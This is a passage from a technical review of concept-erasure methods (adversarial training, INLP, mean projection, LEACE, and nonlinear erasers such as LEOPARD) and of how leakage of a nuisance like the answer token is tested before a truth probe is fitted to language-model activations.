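A fixed classifier can also fail on new data that still contains the attribute, because the encoder may represent it differently there. Suppose one activation is positive for "Yes" and negative for "No" on bare questions, but the signs are reversed on questions that follow an instruction. A classifier fitted on the bare questions would get every instructed question wrong, although a refitted one would get them all right. Reusing the old classifier only tests whether its pattern transfers, so finding out whether the new activations contain the signal requires fitting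 another classifier on part of the new data and testing it on the rest.

A leak confined to one dataset can still harm a truth probe, because the probe trains on that dataset too. If the leaked pattern helps predict truth there, the probe can learn it and then lose accuracy on data where the pattern doesn't hold. The probe would not necessarily favour "Yes" answers on the new data, the analogue of the bias Barrett and colleagues looked for. The original test on a single collection shows what a new probe could exploit during training, and the transfer test shows whether the resulting errors would follow the same attribute on other data.

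Both copies of a question in a contrast pair should go on the same side of the fresh classifier's train/test split. If they are separated, a classifier that memorises questions will tend to give the test copy the label of the training copy, which is always wrong. This can lower accuracy and hide a real leak.

### A synthetic test

In real text, a general signal is hard to tell from a quirk of the sample. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, avoided this problem by generating their own data. Each example was a pair of strings such as "ab" and "ba", up to 30 letters long, and the task was to say whether both began with the same letter. The nuisance was whether a string contained the letter "c". Since "c" never came first, the encoder could solve the task perfectly without that information.

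They trained an LSTM that reads in both directions, with gradient reversal and six values of λ from 0.5 to 5. The fresh classifier then learned to detect "c" from the representations of 23,732 new strings, half of them with a "c", and they tested it on another 5,000. None of these strings had appeared in the encoder's training data. The researchers repeated the experiment with "c" distributed in four different ways in that training data:

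| Strings containing "c" in the encoder's training data | Fresh classifier, no adversary | Lowest accuracy with an adversary | Highest accuracy with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 90.3% | 94.5% | 100% |
| First strings that begin with "a" | 93.6% | 62.3% | 100% |
| All strings that begin with "a" | 91.1% | 68.8% | 100% |
| Both strings, whenever the pair matches | 100% | 87.0% | 98.7% |

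Task accuracy stayed at about 98% or higher throughout. When "c" occurred at random, adversarial training made it easier to detect at every value of λ, even though the task did not depend on it. The lowest detection accuracy, 94.5%, implies a leak of at least 0.69 bits, far more than in the Twitter experiments. "Contains a c" also means the same thing in every sample, so Barrett and colleagues' objection does not apply.

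The adversary's accuracy in these runs was between 38.9% and 49.4%. The low end should have been a warning that the signal remained, since reversing every prediction would raise 38.9% to 61.1%. The encoder may have reversed the signal before the adversary could adjust, as in the two-number game described earlier. That would explain a score so far below 50%, but Ravichander and colleagues did not test this.

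They also varied the adversary's size from 100 to 10,000 units, in one or two hidden layers. Some sizes lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy, but the best size depended on how "c" was distributed. Together with Elazar and Goldberg's results, this suggests that a researcher can't choose an adequate adversary in advance and has to test each encoder after training.

Another of their experiments shows why recovering a signal does not prove that the encoder uses it. They trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A fresh classifier could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the encoder was trained on the same amount of data containing both tenses. When the encoders started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, both figures fell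 to between 63% and 64%. Much of the information about tense had therefore come from the pretrained vectors.

This distinction matters a great deal when the question is whether an existing classifier discriminates by race, but it is less reassuring for truth probes. Researchers fit a truth probe after the removal, so it can use any signal it can decode, including one that the encoder's own task head ignored.

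### Tests on recent models

Recent studies have repeated the test on larger models and other kinds of data. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise hospital stays while trying to remove the patient's recorded race from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They applied a linear adversary with gradient reversal to that activation, and fine-tuning changed only small weight matrices added to the frozen model. They then fitted a logistic regression and a small neural network to predict race, using 20,000 examples, and tested them on 2,500 examples from other patients. The five race labels were equally common, so chance accuracy was 20%.

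At the chosen stopping point, the logistic regression scored 20.3% and the neural network 20.6%, with chance inside both confidence intervals. However, there was little signal to remove from that activation, since the classifiers scored only 23.0% and 21.9% on the same model fine-tuned without adversarial pressure. After 800 more steps of adversarial training, both classifiers were back to about 23%. Stronger adversarial pressure did not lower that figure by the end of training, although the largest λ halved a standard measure of summary quality.

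The signal was much stronger in the average of the last-layer activations over all the prompt tokens than in the last token's activation alone. Liu and colleagues found that a logistic regression on this average could predict race with about 32% accuracy, even in the model where accuracy from the last token was close to chance. Training a nonlinear adversary directly on the average reduced this only to 30.8% on validation data. Removing the signal at one token is therefore weak evidence that it is gone from the rest of the model. A truth probe that reads a single token needs only that token to be clean, but a probe that averages over tokens needs its own test.

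Liu and colleagues' method for choosing when to stop training is worth copying. They saved the model at intervals, fitted a fresh logistic regression to each saved version, and kept the version with the best summaries among those with low leakage on validation patients. They used the test patients only after making that choice. A training curve is a poor substitute for this check, because the mouse gene-activity models in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* leaked their attributes even though the adversary's loss had risen and levelled off, which is usually taken as a sign of success.

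A fresh classifier may also fail because the encoder has destroyed nearly all the information in the representation. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) describes a representation for image generation that should identify a person without revealing 40 other attributes. Gradient reversal cut the average AUROC of fresh linear probes for those attributes from 0.890 to 0.640, but the representation became almost constant, and searching with it found the right person only 0.1% of the time. With a method based on estimating mutual information, searches found the right person 78% of the time, but the average AUROC fell only to 0.840.

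### Choosing what the fresh classifier can use

When the nuisance correlates with the target, a fresh classifier can predict the nuisance better than chance even if adversarial training has completely removed the nuisance signal. In the earlier set of 100 questions, 80 of the true completions end in "Yes" and 80 of the false ones end in "No", so a classifier that detects only truth can predict the answer token with 80% accuracy.

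Elazar and Goldberg found the same problem in datasets they built so that the attribute correlated with the task. In one example, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. They trained and tested the fresh classifier on balanced data, so that sentiment would not help predict the attribute. When the attribute was race and the task was sentiment, the classifier predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Every larger adversary they tried left more race information than the standard one, but using five standard adversaries together reduced accuracy to 58.6%.

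*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses a stricter version, fitting a separate nuisance classifier within each target class. For a truth probe, one classifier would predict "Yes" or "No" among true completions and another among false ones, with the two answers weighted equally in each group. Because truth is constant within each group, any success shows conditional leakage, which is information about the answer token beyond what truth alone provides.

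*Association Restoration Test* (2026) examined several methods for stopping classifiers from relying on a shortcut. Some of the classifiers made fewer mistakes caused by the shortcut, but fresh probes fitted within each class could still predict the shortcut attribute about as well as they could from a classifier with ordinary training. The evidence concerns shortcut removal in general rather than gradient reversal, but it shows that a classifier can make fewer such mistakes without losing the shortcut information.

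The type of classifier matters as much as its data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this on image classifiers and language models of up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used penalties based on the models' activations to train them not to rely on a concept, or not to express it. The concepts included the background of a photograph, excessive agreement with the user, and harmful content. After training, the researchers checked whether the concept could still be detected by the original probe, a new linear probe on the same layer, and a nonlinear probe.

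In most settings, a linear probe refitted after training recovered the concept. The original probe was less reliable, and in some language-model runs its performance fell substantially while a refitted one still worked well. The original probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that training removed the concept. Fel and colleagues welcome this recovery because they want developers to be able to keep monitoring a model after training it, but it would be a failure for a researcher who wants to remove an answer-token signal.

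Refitted linear probes sometimes missed a signal that nonlinear probes could still find. One image experiment applied a linear erasure method at a middle layer to remove information about the background of bird photographs. At that layer, a refitted linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. In some runs that targeted the final layer, even a refitted nonlinear probe fell close to chance, which Fel and colleagues interpret as genuine erasure. A linear probe alone could not have distinguished these two outcomes.

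## What does linear erasure guarantee, and what can nonlinear methods add?

Linear erasure calculates a change to fixed activations instead of training an encoder against an adversary. For its best-known form, LEACE, there is a proof that no linear classifier fitted to the erased activations can do better than a constant guess at predicting the erased signal. Nonlinear methods aim to protect against every kind of classifier, but the evidence for them is mostly experimental. The LEACE proof also shows the limits of its guarantee.

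### From many deletions to one

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), compared with R-LACE earlier, trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction of its weights from the activations, and repeats. Each deletion moves the activations into the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors its weights score as zero. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) runs this loop until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

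A small example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose activations have two coordinates, "Yes" texts average (1, 1) and "No" texts (−1, −1), and the first coordinate is much less noisy than the second. The classifier will put nearly all its weight on the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves averages of 1 and −1 on the second, which the next classifier will use to separate the texts.

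Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words in a large vocabulary. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

Mean projection gets to the same point in one step. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, delete the direction that joins the two averages,

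δ = μ_yes − μ_no.

In the example, δ is (2, 2), and deleting it moves both averages to (0, 0). The R-LACE paper had identified δ as the best direction to delete for least-squares regression. INLP tends to miss δ because the classifier in its experiments, a support vector machine, places its boundary in the widest gap between the classes. The boundary therefore depends mainly on the few points nearest the gap, while δ depends on all the points.

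On the same word vectors, a single mean projection reduced linear accuracy about as far as INLP did, although INLP usually needs 10 to 15 rounds. A nonlinear classifier still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after INLP. On one check of quality, similarities between INLP's vectors correlated better with human judgements of word similarity (0.489, against 0.373 for mean projection). But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by deleting random directions after mean projection, so the benefit did not come from removing gender information.

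### Why equal averages are enough

Mean projection makes the two averages equal. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that activations are protected against linear classifiers exactly when these averages are equal. By their definition, activations linearly guard a nuisance if no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss (one whose graph curves upward), such as log loss or squared error.

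Equal averages are sufficient to prevent a linear predictor with the score w · h + b from beating a constant guess under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the predictor's average loss over a group of texts is at least the loss at the group's average score. That average score is w · μ_yes + b for the "Yes" texts and w · μ_no + b for the "No" texts. If μ_yes = μ_no, the two average scores are equal, so giving that one score to every text does at least as well as the predictor.

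Equal averages are also necessary. Suppose that a share p of the texts end in "Yes", and let Z be 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The best constant guess has w = 0 and gives every text a probability of p. At that point, the gradient of the log loss with respect to w is

E[(p − Z)h] = −p(1 − p)(μ_yes − μ_no).

If the averages differ, the gradient isn't zero, and a small step from w = 0 towards δ gives a lower loss than the constant guess. The left-hand side also equals the negative of the covariance between the activation and the label, so the covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

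The result also settles a problem that R-LACE left open, because it means the exact formula for regression protects against logistic regression too.

### The LEACE formula

Many maps make the averages equal, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the map with the smallest mean squared change to the activations, among all maps that multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ).

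The factors act from right to left:

- **h − μ** centres the activation by subtracting the overall average.
- **W** whitens it. W is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ, and after this step every direction has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates correlate.
- **P** is an orthogonal projection that keeps only the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the nuisance label.
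- **W⁺** undoes the whitening, and subtracting the result from h removes that part of the activation.

With two answers, P keeps at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of leakage from erased embeddings, points out. If Σ is invertible, the formula then reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction is a linear estimate of how strongly the activation resembles a "Yes" text. Σ⁻¹ makes this estimate account for noise and for correlations between coordinates. LEACE moves the activation along δ by that amount. Mean projection also moves it along δ, but without using Σ.

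For example, let Z now be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and let T be some other feature, also +1 or −1 and independent of Z. Suppose the activation is (T, T + Z):

| T | Z | Activation | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

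The averages for "Yes" and "No" differ only in the second coordinate, so mean projection sets that coordinate to zero. LEACE uses the first coordinate to determine how much of the second comes from T, and subtracts only the rest. Its mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest one on a fixed line or plane, but guardedness doesn't require the results to lie on that particular line or plane, so LEACE can use one that needs a smaller change.

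For a truth probe, this advantage can disappear. Both maps send only the direction δ to zero, so an invertible linear map converts one set of erased activations into the other. A linear probe refitted without regularisation will therefore score the same after either. The size of the change matters more when the erased activations go back into the model. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, fitting the erasers in order because a change at one layer alters the activations at all later ones. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that, for a two-valued nuisance, is identical to mean projection. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

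### How much else does each method remove?

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by erasing that property from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. The test is informative only if the eraser removes little else, so it is a good way to compare erasers.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran it on BERT with three properties of words: their grammatical relation to other words (41 classes), a fine-grained part of speech (45 classes) and a coarse one (12 classes). As a control, they deleted an equal number of random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94.1% before any erasure, and changed as follows:

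| Property erased | INLP | Random control | Mean projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP badly damaged the model on the first two properties, but random deletion did even more harm, so this isn't evidence that BERT was using them. The harm came from the number of deletions. INLP made 779 for grammatical relations, in a space of only 768 dimensions, while mean projection and LEACE made 41. With those two methods, random deletion had almost no effect and targeted deletion always did more damage.

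Two further checks also suggest that INLP removes more than the target property. For grammatical relations, the average cosine similarity between original and erased activations was 0.31 after INLP, 0.83 after mean projection and 0.92 after LEACE, where 1 means no change in direction. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the model the correct labels alongside the erased activations, which should restore performance if the eraser removed only the property. Accuracy recovered to 96.6–96.8% for mean projection and LEACE on all three properties, but only to 87.1% for INLP on grammatical relations.

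INLP's results also vary from run to run, because its classifiers start from random weights and the number of rounds depends on the trained classifiers. In the original amnesic probing study, the random control for the fine part of speech left accuracy at 56.5%, far above INLP's 12.3%, which suggested that BERT uses the property. In the repeat, INLP needed more rounds and accuracy under the control fell to 4.9%, so the comparison no longer supported that conclusion. Mean projection and LEACE did support it. The comparison covers only BERT and reports a single run of each experiment, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

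Newly trained linear classifiers gave less clear-cut results. After LEACE, they identified grammatical relations with 14.3% accuracy, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common relation, and fine-grained part of speech with 16.3%, compared with 13.2%. This doesn't contradict the proof, which guarantees less than it may first appear to.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof is about loss, but researchers usually report accuracy or AUROC. *Null It Out* had defined guarding by accuracy, and the two definitions can disagree. Suppose each activation is a single number, with values of 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four "Yes" texts and 0 for four "No" texts. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and a logistic regression gives every text a 50% probability of "Yes". But a cut-off at 0.5 gets seven of the eight texts right, and the AUROC is 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the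 same point about AUROC, which depends on the ranking of scores rather than their averages.

The outlier at −3 causes the trouble. Haghighatkhah and colleagues knew of this weakness and proposed a variant that joins the classes' Tukey medians, which are centres that outliers hardly affect. With one coordinate, the Tukey median is the ordinary median, which is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", so the variant would delete the signal. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of mistakes that any linear classifier must make afterwards, but they recommend mean projection in practice because Tukey medians are very slow to compute in hundreds of dimensions.

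The averages are also equal only for the texts used to fit the eraser. New texts will have slightly different averages, and these small errors add up over thousands of dimensions. Suppose that activations have 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true averages for "Yes" and "No" differ by a vector δ of length 4. Before erasure, the best linear classifier is right 98% of the time. With 500 texts of each kind, the error in the estimate of δ has a length of about √(4,096 × 2/500) ≈ 4, as long as δ itself. The deleted direction is then off by about 45 degrees, and a linear classifier trained on plenty of new texts can still reach 92% accuracy. With 50,000 texts of each kind, that accuracy falls to 58%. LEACE deletes the same direction as mean projection, so it leaves the same signal.

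Contrast pairs should do better than this for a given number of texts, because the two copies share most of their wording and much of the error cancels. The erasure still has to be checked on other texts, because a new classifier fitted to the eraser's own training texts will find nothing, however poor the estimate is. A guarantee for a whole dataset can also fail within part of it. *Null It Out* gives the example of biographies in which gender is hidden overall but detectable among nurses.

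The widest gap is that the guarantee does not apply to nonlinear classifiers. Take four equally common activations, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and suppose that the text ends in "Yes" when the product of the coordinates is positive:

| Activation | Product | Answer token |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | Yes |
| (1, −1) | −1 | No |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | No |

Both averages are (0, 0). The covariance with the label is zero, so P is zero and LEACE returns every activation unchanged. But multiplying the two coordinates recovers the answer token perfectly. A network with two hidden units can do the same by computing the absolute value of the coordinates' sum, which is 2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". (A straight line can still cut off one corner and get three of the four right, which is the difference between loss and accuracy again.)

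Contrast pairs have this structure. Let the first coordinate be 1 if the completed text is true, and the second be 1 if the right answer to the question is "Yes". The text ends in "Yes" if it is true and the right answer is "Yes", or if it is false and the right answer is "No". Otherwise it ends in "No". Any activations that represent both facts therefore determine the answer token, even if no single direction represents it. Whether language models also represent such exclusive-or combinations linearly is an empirical question.

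A linear truth probe can't use a signal that exists only in the product of two coordinates, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

### Nonlinear erasers

Kernel methods, an early response, apply linear erasure to a longer list of features that includes nonlinear functions of the activation. If the list for the four points includes the product of the coordinates, the average of that feature is 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", so linear erasure can detect the difference. A kernel is a function that lets the researcher work with a very long list without writing it out. But each kernel corresponds to a particular list, and Belrose and colleagues report that erasers fitted with one kernel did not work well against others. They conjecture that nobody can efficiently protect activations against all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the activations, unless the process that generated the data is known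 in detail.

Later methods combine kernels with a trained network. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) alternate between training an encoder and solving a kernel problem. The kernel supplies smooth functions for detecting the nuisance, and training the encoder reduces what those functions detect. Akbari et al. warn against training the encoder for too long before erasure begins, because it may learn representations too complex for the smooth functions to constrain.

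LEOPARD keeps the eraser linear and makes only the objective nonlinear. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions, and choose it so that the whole distribution of activations, rather than just the average, is the same for both values of the nuisance. They measure the remaining difference with the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

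MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are independent draws from the projected "Yes" activations, and b and b′ from the "No" activations. The kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. MMD² is therefore large when activations lie closer to their own group than to the other, and zero only when the two distributions coincide. LEOPARD adds up five kernels with different widths σ, so that it can pick up both fine and coarse differences.

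For the four points with σ = 1, MMD² is 0.75, although the averages are equal. Projecting onto either coordinate reduces it to zero, because that coordinate is equally often 1 and −1 for both answers. One projection keeps truth and deletes the right answer to the question, while the other does the reverse. LEOPARD's objective is the same for both because it includes no information about truth.

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on frozen BERT activations for biographies, with gender as the nuisance and profession as the task. Plain LEOPARD doesn't force the averages to be exactly equal, so a stronger version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first. The fresh classifiers were small neural networks, and the figures are averaged over five runs. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

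| Eraser | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

LEACE alone barely reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender. LEOPARD reduced it to near chance, but only by discarding about four-fifths of the dimensions, and profession accuracy fell by 14.5 points. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, since some professions have many more women than others. Two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, left gender accuracy at 58.8% and 56.4%, but their profession accuracies were even lower than LEOPARD's, at 55.6% and 51.4%.

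In a test on tweets, the task was to predict sentiment and the nuisance was race, inferred from dialect. LEACE alone reduced race accuracy only from 88.0% to 84.5%. LEACE followed by LEOPARD cut 300 dimensions to 15 and reduced race accuracy to 57.2% (chance is 50%), while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM did better, each with race accuracy at 53.7% and sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the difference to the limits of a linear map, which can remove a nonlinear signal only by deleting every dimension that contributes to it.

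### An eraser that must reconstruct its input

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, drop the restriction to linear maps. They train an encoder that turns the activation h into a code g of 512 numbers, and a decoder that reconstructs h from g together with the nuisance label Z. The loss is

E‖h − decoder(g, Z)‖² + λ · HSIC(g, Z).

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is a kernel measure of dependence. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if g and Z are independent. As in Moyer and colleagues' method, the decoder receives Z directly so that storing Z in g has no benefit. No part of the model is trained against another, so training can't cycle as it did in the two-number game.

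The paper's main theorem describes the ideal outcome. If g is independent of Z, then

I(h; g) = H(h|Z) − H(h|g, Z).

The data fix the first term on the right, and perfect reconstruction makes the second zero. A code that is independent of the nuisance and allows perfect reconstruction therefore retains as much information about the activation as any independent code can. The theorem assumes that the activation combines the nuisance with other content that is independent of it. Simai and colleagues say that training on a finite sample may not reach this ideal, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular trained eraser will reach it.

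For contrast pairs, a code that meets the theorem's ideal may not let a probe recover truth. The question and the answer token together determine the text, and therefore whether it is true. A code that contained everything about the question and nothing about the token would satisfy both of the theorem's conditions, but it would be the same for both copies of a pair, so no probe could tell which copy was true. A different code might keep truth and lose some information about the question, but the objective doesn't favour it. Linear erasure is safer in this respect because truth and the answer token don't correlate in a balanced set, so deleting δ leaves a separate truth direction in place.

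Biographies and tweets don't pose this problem, and the results on them are the best so far. Simai and colleagues measured leakage with networks that had five hidden layers, training each one three times and reporting the highest accuracy. This is a tougher test than the single-layer networks common in earlier work. On BERT activations for the biographies, erasure left gender accuracy at 54.7%, close to the 53.7% from guessing, and lowered profession accuracy from about 80% to 72.3%. At a gender accuracy of about 56%, their method kept about 74% accuracy on profession, while Obliviator kept about 56%, or 61% when its training used the profession labels. INLP, the linear baseline, also had a worse trade-off than the new method. The published figures come from the training run with the best trade-off out of five, although the competing methods' runs were selected the same way.

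### Several failed classifiers are not a proof

Simai and colleagues also attacked their erased codes with a four-layer network, a kernel support vector machine (SVM), and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each code by the labels of the most similar codes.

| Data and nuisance | Most common label | Network | Kernel SVM | Nearest neighbour | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% | 73.3–75.4% |
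| Tweets (user mentions), race | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 69.1–70.7% |
| Tweets (sentiment), race | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% | 62.1–67.2% |

Most of these scores are close to guessing, which is good evidence that little usable signal remains. But the second row shows that the result can depend heavily on the classifier. The network, which resembles the strongest one in Simai and colleagues' search, found a leak of under 3 points, while the much simpler nearest-neighbour method found one of over 7. Testing with the network alone would have missed more than half of that leak, and a fifth classifier might find more.

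An experiment on toxic prompts gives a clearer case of a missed signal. Simai and colleagues altered Qwen2.5-7B's activations with MiMiC, a method that matches the average and covariance of one group of activations to those of another. Newly trained classifiers detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy from the altered activations, compared with 86.8% from the originals. But MiMiC's map is invertible, and when the researchers undid it and trained classifiers again, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Undoing a known map adds no information about toxicity, so the altered activations already contained the signal in a form that the first classifiers failed to learn.

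A statistical test of independence doesn't require choosing a classifier, but its result still depends on the kernel and the amount of data. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC between the code and the race label on held-out tweets, then shuffled the labels 500 times to estimate how large HSIC gets by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate samples, with a threshold that would reject independence in about one sample out of 20 if the code were independent of race. For the dataset on user mentions, the test rejected independence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of those of 2,000, and 13 of those of 5,000. For the sentiment data, the figures were 0, 4 and 10. The erased codes therefore do depend on race, but the test needed more than 1,000 tweets to detect it.

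Testing with more data and more classifiers can't prove that the nuisance is gone. Belrose and colleagues point out that activations could in principle contain it in encrypted form, which no practical classifier could detect. Nobody has shown that language models encrypt answer tokens this way, and a truth probe couldn't detect such a signal either. The more realistic risk is that the probe detects a signal the tests missed, so the fresh classifiers should include one of the same type as the probe, trained on at least as much data as the probe will have.

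## What happens when the nuisance is correlated with truth?

Linear erasure leaves a separate truth direction in place when truth and the answer token are uncorrelated, but in many datasets they are correlated. If "Yes" is the right answer to 90 of 100 questions, then 90% of the true completions end in "Yes", but only 10% of the false ones do. Erasing the token is more likely to remove truth as well when this correlation is stronger.

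### A token classifier that also uses truth

INLP and adversarial training both use a classifier to locate the nuisance. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that such a classifier can put weight on target features even when they don't improve its accuracy. The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if the classes are separable and training runs long enough.

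For example, let the first coordinate of an activation be 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Let the second be positive for "Yes" and negative for "No", so that it predicts the token perfectly by itself. Suppose also that the few texts that break the correlation happen to have a stronger token signal:

| Text | Activation | After INLP's first deletion |
|---|---|---|
| True, "Yes" | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
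| False, "No" | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| True, "No" | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| False, "Yes" | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |

A token classifier that uses only the second coordinate gets every text right with a margin of 1. Adding the two coordinates also gets every text right and increases the margin to √2 (about 1.41). Training therefore gives truth as much weight as the token, and INLP deletes the direction (1, 1). The true "Yes" texts and the false "No" texts, which make up 90% of the set, then land on the same point, so no classifier can tell them apart. The token can still be read from the other 10%. This deletion has destroyed most of the truth signal and left some of the nuisance. A second deletion would set every activation to zero.

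The example depends on where the exceptions lie. If they were at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the largest-margin classifier would ignore truth. Kumar and colleagues' result requires truth features to separate the two tokens among the texts nearest the boundary. They proved that this condition is also necessary when a single coordinate carries the nuisance. The condition is easier to meet when exceptions are rare, because fewer are likely to lie near the boundary.

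The theorem on adversarial training concerns a linear map that reduces a frozen activation to one number, which both the task head and the adversary use. One map passes on only truth features, while another mixes in a little of the token. The adversary's accuracy is the same with both, since truth alone predicts the token to some extent. But the mixed map gives the task head a larger margin if the token agrees with truth on the hardest examples. Under a further assumption about the strength of that agreement, the mixed map also does better on the combined objective. The objective therefore favors moving away from the truth-only map, although the theorem doesn't establish how much of the nuisance will remain after training.

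Both theorems assume that the encoder is frozen, that target and nuisance features occupy separate coordinates, and that the nuisance features predict the nuisance perfectly. Real activations may not meet these conditions. But the last two make the nuisance easier to isolate, so the failures occur even in a relatively easy case.

### Experiments on four datasets

Kumar and colleagues then tested the methods without imposing these assumptions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three real datasets, and used word vectors for a synthetic one. They varied how often the target and nuisance labels agree, from 50% of examples (no correlation) to 99%. In the set of 100 questions above, the labels agree on 90%.

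The INLP experiments started with classifiers that did not use the nuisance, because its value was the same in every training example. The MultiNLI classifier, for instance, was trained only on examples without negation words. An ideal eraser would leave the accuracy of such a classifier unchanged. The adversarial training experiments used ordinary training on the same data as the baseline.

| Dataset | Target | Nuisance | Target accuracy after INLP | Reliance on the nuisance after adversarial training |
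|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words such as "never" | Chance, except with no correlation | Lower, but well above zero |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions a user | Author's gender | Below 60%, except with no correlation | No significant reduction |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment | Author's race | Below 60%, except with no correlation | No significant reduction |
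| Synthetic-Text | Whether a text contains number words | Length | Chance at every correlation | Above zero, although ordinary training gave zero |

INLP ran for 20 rounds and destroyed the target signal sooner when the correlation was stronger. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic data with 80% agreement, target accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds, and by then changing a text's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began. Kumar and colleagues kept the target classifier fixed in these runs, whereas researchers fit a truth probe after erasure. But accuracy also fell when they retrained the classifier after every round, so the mismatch between the old classifier and the new activations can't fully explain the drop.

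The last column of the table measures how badly a classifier does on the exceptions to the correlation. For truth, these are the true "No" texts and the false "Yes" texts. If a probe is right on 60% of them and a probe that can't use the token is right on 80%, the score is |1 − 60/80| = 0.25. A score of zero means the correlation doesn't reduce the probe's accuracy on these texts.

On MultiNLI, the adversary's accuracy stopped falling at about the level the correlation alone would allow. This could happen whether training removed every trace of negation or left some behind. In another run, Kumar and colleagues applied adversarial training to a MultiNLI classifier that hardly relied on negation, and its reliance increased. Trying to protect a truth signal from a correlated cue may therefore introduce the cue.

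### Equal averages and a clean truth score

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any removal method built on a probing classifier will have similar problems. LEACE uses averages instead, but correlation affects those too. Suppose that being true shifts an activation by a vector u, and ending in "Yes" shifts it by v. Let π₁ be the share of "Yes" texts that are true, and π₀ the share of "No" texts that are true. The difference between the two averages is then

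δ = v + (π₁ − π₀)u.

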